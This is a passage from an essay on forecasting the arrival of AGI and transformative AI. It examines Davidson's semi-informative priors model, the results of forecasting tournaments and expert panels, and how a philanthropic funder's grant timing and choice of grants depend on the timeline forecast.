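| 1/50 | 12% | 41% | 2133 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 33% | 2183 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 18% | 2383 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7% | 3083 |

The formula also separates two reasons for doubting that AGI is near. One is that the task looked hard before anybody started (a large *N*), and the other is that people have tried and failed (a large *n*). Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next 16 years is 94% with no failures (*n* = 0) and 20% after 64 years of failure. With *N* = 300, it falls only from 5.1% to 4.2%, because 64 years of failure is unsurprising if the task was already expected to take a long time.

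The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose you start with a 1/100 chance of success each year and then see a century of failure. Your estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/1100 with a tenth of one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson thought a tenth made the update much too large and ten made it much too small, and preferred values between a half and one. Using a half instead of one lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%.

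The start date also has less effect than one might expect. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain, raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also argue for starting in 5000 BC, because people have wanted to automate their work since the first societies. Davidson weighted each year since then by an estimate of technological progress, which made the whole period before 1956 equivalent to only 139 modern years and gave a 3.1% chance by 2036. Counting every year equally lowers the chance to about 0.2%, but technological progress in 3000 BC was far slower than it is now.

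### Choosing the first-trial probability

That leaves *N* as the main input, and nobody can observe it. Davidson looks for reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way, and asks what first-trial probability each suggests. The formula turns a judgement about the chance of success over a long period into a value of *N*. If a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years seems right, then 100/(*N* + 99) = 1/4, so *N* is about 300. If a 50% chance in the first 50 years seems right, *N* is about 50.

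| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested first-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, with less than half a success expected per decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
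| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts' data on how long they took to resolve | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher".

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. The most relevant class includes only fields that succeeded, so it gives little evidence of how many failed, and Davidson allowed for this in his conservative reading. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Choosing 1/100 instead of 1/300 would more than double the estimated chance of AGI by 2036.

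### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which ten people work on AI probably shouldn't count as much as one in which tens of thousands do. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial. One is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. The other is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system.

He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort required. If every additional researcher-year counted equally, exponential growth in the field would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about 20 years, and he saw no grounds for such a precise forecast.

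To find the first-trial probability for research effort, Davidson assumed that the calendar-year version implied research growth of 4.3% a year, the average rate for American research and development from 1930 to 2014. AI research had grown faster, at about 11% a year judging by the number of published papers, so each calendar year of it contained about two and a half normal years' worth of trials. The 64 years of failure become about 160 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. With *N* = 300, the chance of success by 2036 is 40/499, or 8%. The extra past failures lower the estimate, but the extra future trials raise it by more.

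Counting computation gives the highest estimate, about 15%, because computation had grown fastest. Its price fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to fall by another two by 2036. He also considered cases in which spending on the largest training run rose from about $4.6 million, for GPT-3, to $100 million or $100 billion.

One variant can be worked out by hand. Suppose AGI needs more computation than running a human brain for two weeks (10²¹ FLOP), and there is an 80% chance that it needs no more than all of evolution used (10⁴¹ FLOP). If the 80% is spread evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude in between, each has a 4% chance of containing the amount AGI needs. By 2020, training runs had passed nearly three of them without producing AGI, which raises the chance for each remaining order of magnitude to about 4.5%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then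 15% in the low-spending case, which covers another 3.3 orders of magnitude, and 28% in the high-spending case, which covers 6.3.

These calculations bring back some of the inside view that the person in isolation was supposed to lack. The brain estimate is Carlsmith's and the evolution estimate is Cotra's. For another variant, Davidson compared the value of research and computation using the same 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition from which Cotra had drawn the wrong conclusion about algorithmic progress. He acknowledged that using the biological figures departed somewhat from the spirit of the report, but defended them as a rough check. Still, the semi-informative priors report is less independent of the biological anchors report than its opening question suggests.

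### The combined estimate

Davidson's final forecast is a weighted mixture of these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible. He also adjusted the weights to account for AGI not having been developed by 2020. If one version implied a 50% chance of no AGI by then and another implied 25%, the first version's weight relative to the second's should double. His low case combines several cautious choices and his high case several bold ones, so he considered both quite extreme.

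| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

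The 8% is roughly what you get by giving 30% weight each to the estimates of 4%, 8% and 15%. The 4% is based only on the passage of time, while the two higher estimates depend on AI research and computation continuing to grow unusually fast.

The chance is still only 20% by 2100, so the forecast has no median date this century, and neither does the high case. One reason is that Davidson assumed that after 2036 growth in the number of researchers would slow to the ordinary 4.3% a year and spending on the largest training run would stop rising, so new trials would arrive less often. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, the combined forecast doesn't reach 10% until about 2044.

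The median is also late because each failed trial lowers the estimated chance that the next will succeed, and no amount of effort is ever certain to be enough. With *N* = 300 and yearly trials, there is still a 6% chance that AGI takes more than 5,000 years. Davidson's main model can't represent the view that AGI will almost certainly arrive by a given date, or by the time training uses as much computation as evolution did, and he recommended a different distribution for such cases. The late median mostly reflects the decision to leave out anything that might suggest an end point, rather than a finding that AGI is a century or more away.

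Open Philanthropy's two reports gave very different median dates, but their probabilities for 2036 were much closer. Cotra had given TAI a 15% chance by then, and Davidson gave AGI about half that.

### Objections and replies

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the copy of Epoch's guide on the forum LessWrong, objected that AI research never had a clear-cut first trial. The reader saw no sensible way to assign a probability to such a trial, let alone one that affects all later trials, and called the prior useless.

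The division into trials is less of a problem than this suggests. A first-trial probability of 1/300 per year is equivalent to believing in 1956 that AGI had even odds of taking more than 299 years. That belief makes sense even if nobody can say what the first trial was. With monthly trials and the same 299-year median, the formula still gives 4.2% (192/4,548) for the period to 2036. Results from Laplace's rule do depend on the length of the trials, because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it is.

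A better objection is to the assumption that the chance of success is constant. AGI surely needed many advances that build on one another, so it could hardly have arrived in 1957. Davidson tried models in which researchers must complete several independent tasks, or several steps in order, keeping the chance of AGI in the first century fixed. This shifts probability from the early decades to later ones. With *N* = 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with a hundred.

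Adding obstacles raises the probability because the model includes no information about how many tasks remained in 2020, and there might have been only one. Knowing the number would change the answer enormously. Even with Laplace's overoptimistic starting probability of 50%, a task that had resisted 64 years of effort would have a 20% chance of being completed by 2036, so the chance of completing three such independent tasks would be 20% cubed, or 0.8%. Davidson's replies show that the model's structure matters little to somebody who has no idea what is missing, but they don't help somebody who thinks they know.

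Another problem with the reference classes is that they fit too many things. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's announcement on the EA Forum, suggested that the same prior should work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If each had an 8% chance by 2036, we should expect a surprising number of such breakthroughs.

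Davidson had anticipated this objection. He used the second class in his table to check that the method doesn't predict too many transformative technologies at once, and he took his upper limit of 1/100 from it. He also argued that most such projects would need different inputs. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, so that project has many more failures to count, and few serious scientists work on it now. AGI has had a large field working on it, with research effort and computation growing fast, and the existence of humans shows that general intelligence is physically possible.

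This reply works for alchemy but less well for longevity medicine, which also has serious scientists and a reasonable claim to be feasible. Davidson suggested testing the method on old predictions, by collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century and checking whether his probabilities would have matched what happened, but he left that for future research.

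Another comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that the prior should point to an earlier date. If the number of people interested in when AI will arrive grows exponentially until it arrives, most of them live shortly before then. Anyone who assumes they are a typical member of this group should therefore put the median arrival date only one doubling of the group away. But people in any growing field could reason this way at any time, and everyone who did so early on would have been wrong. Researcher-year trials count the same growth as additional effort, which is much more clearly connected to whether AGI gets built.

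The most serious complaint is that the method leaves out most of what people know about AI, including what current systems can do, how fast they are improving, how much computation AGI might need (apart from the biological figures) and what AI researchers expect. Davidson agreed that for some readers this is the most important evidence. He offered his result as a starting point and described how other evidence might change it. He thought the obvious shortcomings of AI in 2021 should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, and that the surveys and Cotra's report should raise it for the coming decades.

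Epoch AI compared the main timeline models in a 2023 review. Its staff rated Davidson's the best of the outside-view models, though they did not necessarily endorse its conclusions. They found that inside-view models generally gave earlier dates than outside-view models. Judgement-based forecasts were closer to the inside view and often earlier still. For example, the forecasting team Samotsvety had a median of 2043. People who were free to use any evidence mostly ended up far from Davidson's prior. They could all have been wrong, but this suggests they thought the evidence he left out outweighed the prior.

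### The prior after five more years

Davidson calculated in advance how his forecast would change if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025. His central probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Nobody had built AGI by then, at least by his definition, so the report's figure for a reader in 2026 is 4.6%.

This is a strange result, given that language models became able to write working software in those years. It follows from the question, because the person in isolation learns only that AGI hasn't arrived. With yearly trials and *N* = 300, the chance of AGI was 4.2% for the 16 years after 2020 and is 16/384, also 4.2%, for the 16 years after 2025. A funder who relied on this version alone would have had no reason to act more urgently in 2026 than in 2020.

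The versions that count effort do reflect some of what has happened. Crox's figures for effective compute imply that physical computation in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it grew by 3.3 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2026, as much as Davidson's low-spending case allowed by 2036. In the variant that gives each order of magnitude an equal probability, the failure to reach AGI by 2026 raises the probability for each remaining one to about 5.3%. Ten more years of the same growth would cover another 5.5 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of about 29% by 2036. Growth may well slow before then, but the same report still supports 3% for the rest of the period if you count years (11/379) and close to 30% if you count computation, so anyone who quotes its 8% is in effect taking a position on what drives progress in AI.

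The part of the report that has lasted best is its answer to sceptics who argue that AGI must be very unlikely soon because researchers have promised it for decades and never delivered. On Davidson's analysis, that record of failure can bring the probability of AGI by 2036 down to around 5%, but can't by itself bring it much lower. To get to 1%, you have to have believed before anybody started that AGI would probably take many centuries. The record does count against great confidence in a very early date if that confidence rests on a general optimism somebody could equally have had in 1956. It has much less force against a forecast based on what AI systems have started to do since 2020, because the analysis leaves that evidence out. Davidson himself took an inside view in his 2023 model of takeoff speeds.

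## Commissioned tournaments and expert panels

While its own staff were writing reports, Open Philanthropy also paid outsiders to forecast AI progress. It commissioned a set of forecasting questions in 2019. In 2021 it funded another set, run by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers Karnofsky had relied on in 2016. Many of these questions have resolved and their forecasts have been scored, which has not yet happened for any forecast of transformative AI.

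### How a tournament differs from a survey

The organisers of a forecasting tournament write questions with a closing date and a rule for deciding the result. For example, forecasters might predict the highest accuracy any AI system will have reached on a named test by 30 June 2022. They can often revise their answers and read each other's arguments. When the date arrives, the organisers score everyone and pay the better forecasters more. Survey respondents, by contrast, usually answer in minutes, and nobody scores their answers.

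The scoring rule has to make it pay to be honest. A common one is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who privately believes 30% but reports *p* can expect a score of

0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*² = *p*² − 0.6*p* + 0.3.

This is lowest at *p* = 0.3, where it equals 0.21. Reporting either 10% or 50% raises it to 0.25, so a forecaster does worse by understating or overstating their probability.

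Organisers can't score a forecast until its question resolves. They can't pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2050, so they mostly score short-range questions and hope that the skill carries over to long-range ones. 80,000 Hours warns in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that people who are good at forecasting current events could be poor at forecasting something distant and radically new.

### The 2019 tournament

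Open Philanthropy paid $121,124 to Hypermind, a company whose forecasters compete for money, to run a tournament with Metaculus on computing hardware, benchmark scores, research output and economic indicators. The payment was about two thirds of what Open Philanthropy had given AI Impacts by the end of 2021.

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the Metaculus forecasts and found no overall bias, but the forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers. Their performance was also mediocre. They averaged 0.7, against 2.2 for comparable questions on the site, on a scale where spreading probability evenly over the whole range scores zero.

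Prieto suggested, with reservations, that AI systems may be improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while their effects elsewhere lag behind. The hardware questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

### Steinhardt's Hypermind forecasts

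In August 2021 Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, asked Hypermind's forecasters to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks in June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters gave probability distributions, so he could check both how far off their central guesses were and whether the results fell within the range they thought likely. In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded the work, probably by paying Hypermind directly. This would explain why another commenter's search of the grants database had found nothing.

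| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, high school and above | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. They had expected a MATH score of about 52% in 2025, and AI systems came within two points of that three years early. The timing exaggerates the miss a little, because the record result came out on the day the question closed.

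Low pay might explain some of the error. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for 60 to 70 people over four years, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, whose forecasters had no such limit. They gave only about a one in four chance that a model would score above 50% on MATH by 2026.

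Steinhardt, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, and he called their 2025 figure for MATH a big update. A year later, he learned that their forecasts had also been too low.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd about equal at the top. The results fell comfortably within both of their forecast distributions. Hypermind came last. It did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside its expected range. The better forecasters seem to have adjusted after one bad surprise, though two benchmarks are little evidence for ranking anyone. Metaculus may also have done well because many of its users follow AI closely.

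### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Hadshar compared this tournament's inputs with Cotra's. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The institute used the second reward to encourage careful thought about questions that nobody could score for decades.

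It is less clear that Open Philanthropy paid for these forecasts than that it paid for Steinhardt's. Its funding for the institute includes $358,850 for a separate project on forecasts about tests that would warn of dangerous AI capabilities.

Exchanging arguments improved the forecasts somewhat. The superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024, because they had missed Minerva, a Google system that had just raised the record from about 7% to 50%. They raised their forecasts in the later stages, though not enough, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning against underestimating progress. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

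| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

People in forum debates cite other figures for the superforecasters' Olympiad forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suspects that forecasters told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear, said the superforecasters gave the result a 1% chance, and someone replying to him read the original report as implying at least 5%. By any of these figures, the superforecasters thought the result very unlikely.

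The four mistakes are related, because the same few language models set the records and anyone who underestimated those models would have missed on all four questions. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it turned out to be and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

The participants also forecast the cost of the largest AI training run. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* gives the superforecasters' figures as $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. These imply that the cost doubles about every eight years, which fits the seven to eleven years in Hadshar's comparison. Cotra had assumed $1 billion by 2025, and Crox later found that her spending assumptions had held up well. If he is right, the largest training run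 by 2025 cost about ten times what the superforecasters expected for 2030.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did worse than two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median beat extending the trend. Simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

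The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy so far and their estimates of existential risk by 2100. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of views, so the scores gave little help to a funder deciding whose long-range forecasts to adopt. More questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

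### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the institute set up a three-year panel, LEAP, to track how the same people change their minds as AI improves, which a single tournament can't show. The panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), collects monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in the industry, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

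In April and May 2026 the panelists answered questions about AGI. To meet the demanding definition, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Then they gave a date, assuming this would happen.

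The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier.

Those years all leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Accounting for that chance gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and moves the experts' overall median to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore too strong a summary. The overall median is also later than the 2042 median for HLMI in the latest AI Impacts survey, although HLMI includes physical work and is in most respects the harder standard. The requirement that a majority of a panel agree may explain some of the difference.

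The Forecasting Research Institute can resolve questions that have no obvious measure by asking what a panel will agree on, but the answers are easy to misread. An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. Someone nearly certain of moderate progress might still expect a third of her colleagues to call it rapid, so an answer of 33% for rapid progress isn't a 33% probability that it will happen. After critics pointed out an error over this, the institute revised its white paper and *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) makes a separate complaint that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left sceptics no good option.

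AI progress has already outpaced LEAP's near-term forecasts on one programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on its hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. However, the score was based on only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three.

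When the spring 2026 survey opened, the best AI system could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability, as measured by METR. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Superforecasters, who had expected slower progress than the experts in 2022, now expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast. Both groups had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 since the previous summer, and the superforecasters had raised theirs by about twice as much.

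### How the errors compare with Open Philanthropy's own

Outside forecasters repeatedly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests. Their predicted dates were about three years too late for MATH and nearly five years too late for the programming benchmark. Neither figure measures how late their AGI dates are.

Spending on training allows the cleanest comparison with Open Philanthropy's staff, because both Cotra and the superforecasters forecast it. Cotra was much closer. Her large mistake was to underestimate how much better algorithms would let developers get out of each unit of computation. The forecasters in the 2019 tournament may have made a similar mistake, since they expected more computing hardware and lower test scores than actually occurred. This is only a loose parallel, because the hardware questions were about supercomputers.

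Paying for more outside opinion in 2022 would therefore not have corrected Cotra's median, which was too late. Judging by Hadshar's comparison, it would probably have made the median even later. In August 2022, Cotra moved her own dates earlier while the superforecasters were still revising their forecasts.

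## How a timeline forecast can change a grant decision

To act on a forecast of when advanced AI will probably arrive, a funder also needs a view of what the AI will do to the world and what a grant can achieve beforehand. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel on which seven or eight of roughly ten people expected AGI by 2030, which the moderator defined as AI that could do everything humans can. Eight panelists expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked some of them how both could be true, they backed away from the moderator's definition and said that AGI might mean something much milder. Someone who expects AGI soon only in that milder sense has little reason to fund safety work.

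### Where the date enters

A funder's decision to enter the field at all depends little on when transformative AI is expected to arrive. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), wrote that he would have kept AI as a focus area even if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, because he thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh a long wait. The decision depends on the total probability that such AI arrives while present work can still affect it, and moving the median forecast from 2050 to 2070 may barely change that probability.

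The early tail of a forecast matters more for deciding how much to give AI compared with other causes. Karnofsky would have ranked AI lower that year if he had thought advanced AI had a negligible chance of arriving within 20 years. He considered 20 years urgent for a philanthropist because new fields and institutions grow slowly. He was mostly rationing senior staff time, which was scarcer than money.

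By 2019, timelines had become a question about how to divide Open Philanthropy's budget. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that they seemed the most urgent of the factual questions that could affect the split. Open Philanthropy was dividing its giving between work for people alive today, work for animals, and "longtermist" work to protect the distant future, which included AI safety. One method she described treats these as partners who agreed in advance to help whichever of them turned out to have unusually good opportunities. Longtermist work then gets more money if AI risk proves larger or easier to reduce than the partners had assumed. A forecast that confirms their assumption doesn't change the split, even if the forecast is alarming.

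How fast a funder should spend depends on the spread of the timeline forecast as well as its median. Cotra expected the best opportunities in AI to come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Earlier, funders know less about how events will go and have fewer people to fund, and later, other funders may already be providing plenty of money. A funder who was certain that transformative AI was 30 years away could save for two decades and then spend heavily, but a funder with the same median and a wide spread can't do this, because the best period may already have begun.

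*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a model of whether to give now or later. Its inputs are the median and standard deviation of the date of AGI, the starting capital, the return on investments, and the median and spread of the cost of making AGI safe. A similar analysis, Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, argues that funders should probably be spending more now. It estimates that funding in the effective altruism movement grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, which left a lot of money unspent.

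A timeline forecast can also change which kinds of work a funder prefers, because it affects the estimated chance that AI arrives before the work produces results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to school and college students, support for candidates for junior political office, and building a safety field in China take a long time to produce results, so they suit the later dates. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques suit 2027. A fellowship that takes five years to produce a trained researcher loses most of its value if AI arrives in three, but its value hardly depends on whether the median forecast is 2045 or 2055.

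Finally, a timeline forecast can determine whether making a particular grant is better than keeping the money. That depends on the chance that advanced AI arrives while the funder is still holding it. The last-dollar method below makes this easier to see.

### A model with two scenarios

Suppose a funder can spend a dollar either on work that helps only if transformative AI arrives early, say within 16 years, or on work that helps only if it arrives later.

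Let *p* be the chance of early arrival. Count the good that a late-aimed dollar does in a late world as 1, and let *k* be the good that an early-aimed dollar does in an early world. The expected good is *p* × *k* for the early-aimed dollar and 1 − *p* for the late-aimed one, so the funder should aim early when

*p* · *k* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *k* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Chance of early arrival (*p*) | Break-even *k* |
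|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 15% | 5.7 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 35% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1 |

Suppose two funders both have a median forecast of 30 years, but one gives early arrival a 10% chance and the other gives it 25%. If *k* is 5, the first funder gets an expected 0.5 from a dollar aimed at early arrival and 0.9 from one aimed at late arrival, so she should fund for late arrival. The second gets 1.25 from the early-aimed dollar and 0.75 from the late-aimed one, so he should fund mainly for early arrival, even though he thinks it is only a third as likely as late arrival.

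In this model, a new median should change the decision only if it moves *p* across 1/(1 + *k*), which is about 17% when *k* is 5. If the second funder brings his median forward by ten years and raises *p* from 25% to 40%, he keeps funding the same work with more conviction. Cotra's 2022 revision, which raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%, would have changed the decision of a funder whose *k* was between 1.9 and 5.7. It would not have changed the decision of a funder with a *k* of 10, who should already have been aiming early, or of one with a *k* of 1, who should still have been aiming late.

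### Estimating *k*

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives the main reason to think that *k* is large. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work done on it adds roughly the same chance of solving it, so an extra dollar is worth half as much once the total has doubled. If AI arrives late, many more people will have had time to work on safety, so today's dollar adds to a larger total.

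Suppose, for illustration, that spending on relevant work will total $100 million in the early scenario and $900 million in the late one. A dollar aimed at the early scenario then does nine times as much good if that scenario happens as a dollar aimed at the late scenario does if the late one happens, so *k* is 9. If *p*, the probability of the early scenario, is 10%, the two uses have equal expected value. If *p* is 25%, aiming early does three times as much expected good. But *k* falls as funders respond by spending more on the early scenario. Once the early total reaches $300 million, *k* is 3 and a funder who puts *p* at 25% has no reason to prefer either use, which is why a sensible portfolio usually contains some of both.

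Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, defining "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as 20 to 70 years away. Their median answers made "soon" 0.22 times as likely as "later", so *p* is about 18%. They thought today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the later one, since people can see more clearly what that scenario will require. They also expected the later scenario to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the last two figures gives a *k* of 15. With these values of *p* and *k*, work aimed at the early scenario is about three times as valuable as work aimed at the later one.

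That calculation assumes that work done now has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work, so if a funder increases the total by 1% today, the total stays 1% higher until AI arrives, whenever that is. Future work then doesn't dilute the grant, so only the amount of past work matters. The median answer was that the later scenario had received three times as much work, so *k* is 3 and late-aimed work is about one and a half times as valuable.

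Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and leaned weakly towards more work on early arrival. He also suspected that people avoid such work because they hate to look silly, since someone who spends 20 years preparing for an unlikely early arrival will probably seem in hindsight to have wasted that time.

The individual answers were far apart. In the first model, the lowest estimates of relevance and total work give a *k* of 0.7 and the highest give 90. By comparison, Cotra's 2022 revision changed the break-even *k* by a factor of three. A funder unsure of both numbers could easily learn more from studying *k* than from another forecast of the date.

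In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought argues that *k* may be low for money in particular. It accepts that worlds where advanced AI arrives early are more neglected and carry a higher risk that AI systems seize control. But later arrival gives funders time to train people, start organisations and understand the problem better. Funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research at a human level and are under human control. If AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, it is hard to see how anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before then.

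Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. A grant aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce the risk by 30–50% more than one aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would achieve this, but thinks funders have more leverage in the 2035 scenario. So *k* is different for a researcher's time and a donor's money, and a researcher may have good reason to focus on early arrival when a donor does not.

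### The last dollar

If a funder faces diminishing returns, its last grant will be its least valuable. Money spent today can't go towards that grant, so the funder should make every grant that does more good per dollar than the last one would, and save the rest of its money. Cotra described this method to 80,000 Hours in 2021. A funder can use it to decide both how fast to spend and which grants to make, if someone can estimate what the last dollar will buy.

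For work on global poverty, GiveDirectly set a lower bound on how much good Open Philanthropy's money could do. GiveDirectly gives cash to very poor people, and it could absorb more money than Open Philanthropy had without its results getting much worse. Cotra looked for something comparable for the long-term future and settled on research to speed up the response to new viruses. At the time, developing a vaccine or antiviral drug and starting to distribute it took several months to a year, and she thought heavy spending might cut this to a few weeks or a month.

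She assumed the world would eventually acquire this ability anyway, and that the money would bring it forward by perhaps a year, removing part of one year's risk of a civilisation-ending pandemic. She estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per world saved. At that rate, $10 billion buys a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving the world, and a $1 million grant exceeds the threshold if it reduces the risk by more than 1 in 200 million. She meant the figure to be conservative, since she thought AI grants were more cost-effective at the time.

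The date of transformative AI matters much more to Cotra's second estimate, which she had just begun and which drew on her timelines report. She was trying to imagine ten ways of reducing AI risk that could each take a tenth of the money, instead of one enormous programme. How much those would achieve depends on how long the money and the field have to grow, and on whether transformative AI arrives before the money is spent.

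Suppose a funder can invest a dollar at 5% a year and spend it in ten years, when it will have grown to $1.63. If AI arrives first, the dollar does no good. If the chance of that is 12%, holding the dollar is worth 0.88 × $1.63, or $1.43. If the chance is 40%, holding it is worth $0.98. A grant that does 1.2 times as much good per dollar as the grants the funder expects to make in ten years is therefore worse than waiting in the first case and better in the second. But if good opportunities also get 3% worse each year, the value of waiting in the first case falls to $1.06, and the grant is better in both. A funder with a perfect timeline forecast can still make the wrong decision if its other estimates are wrong.

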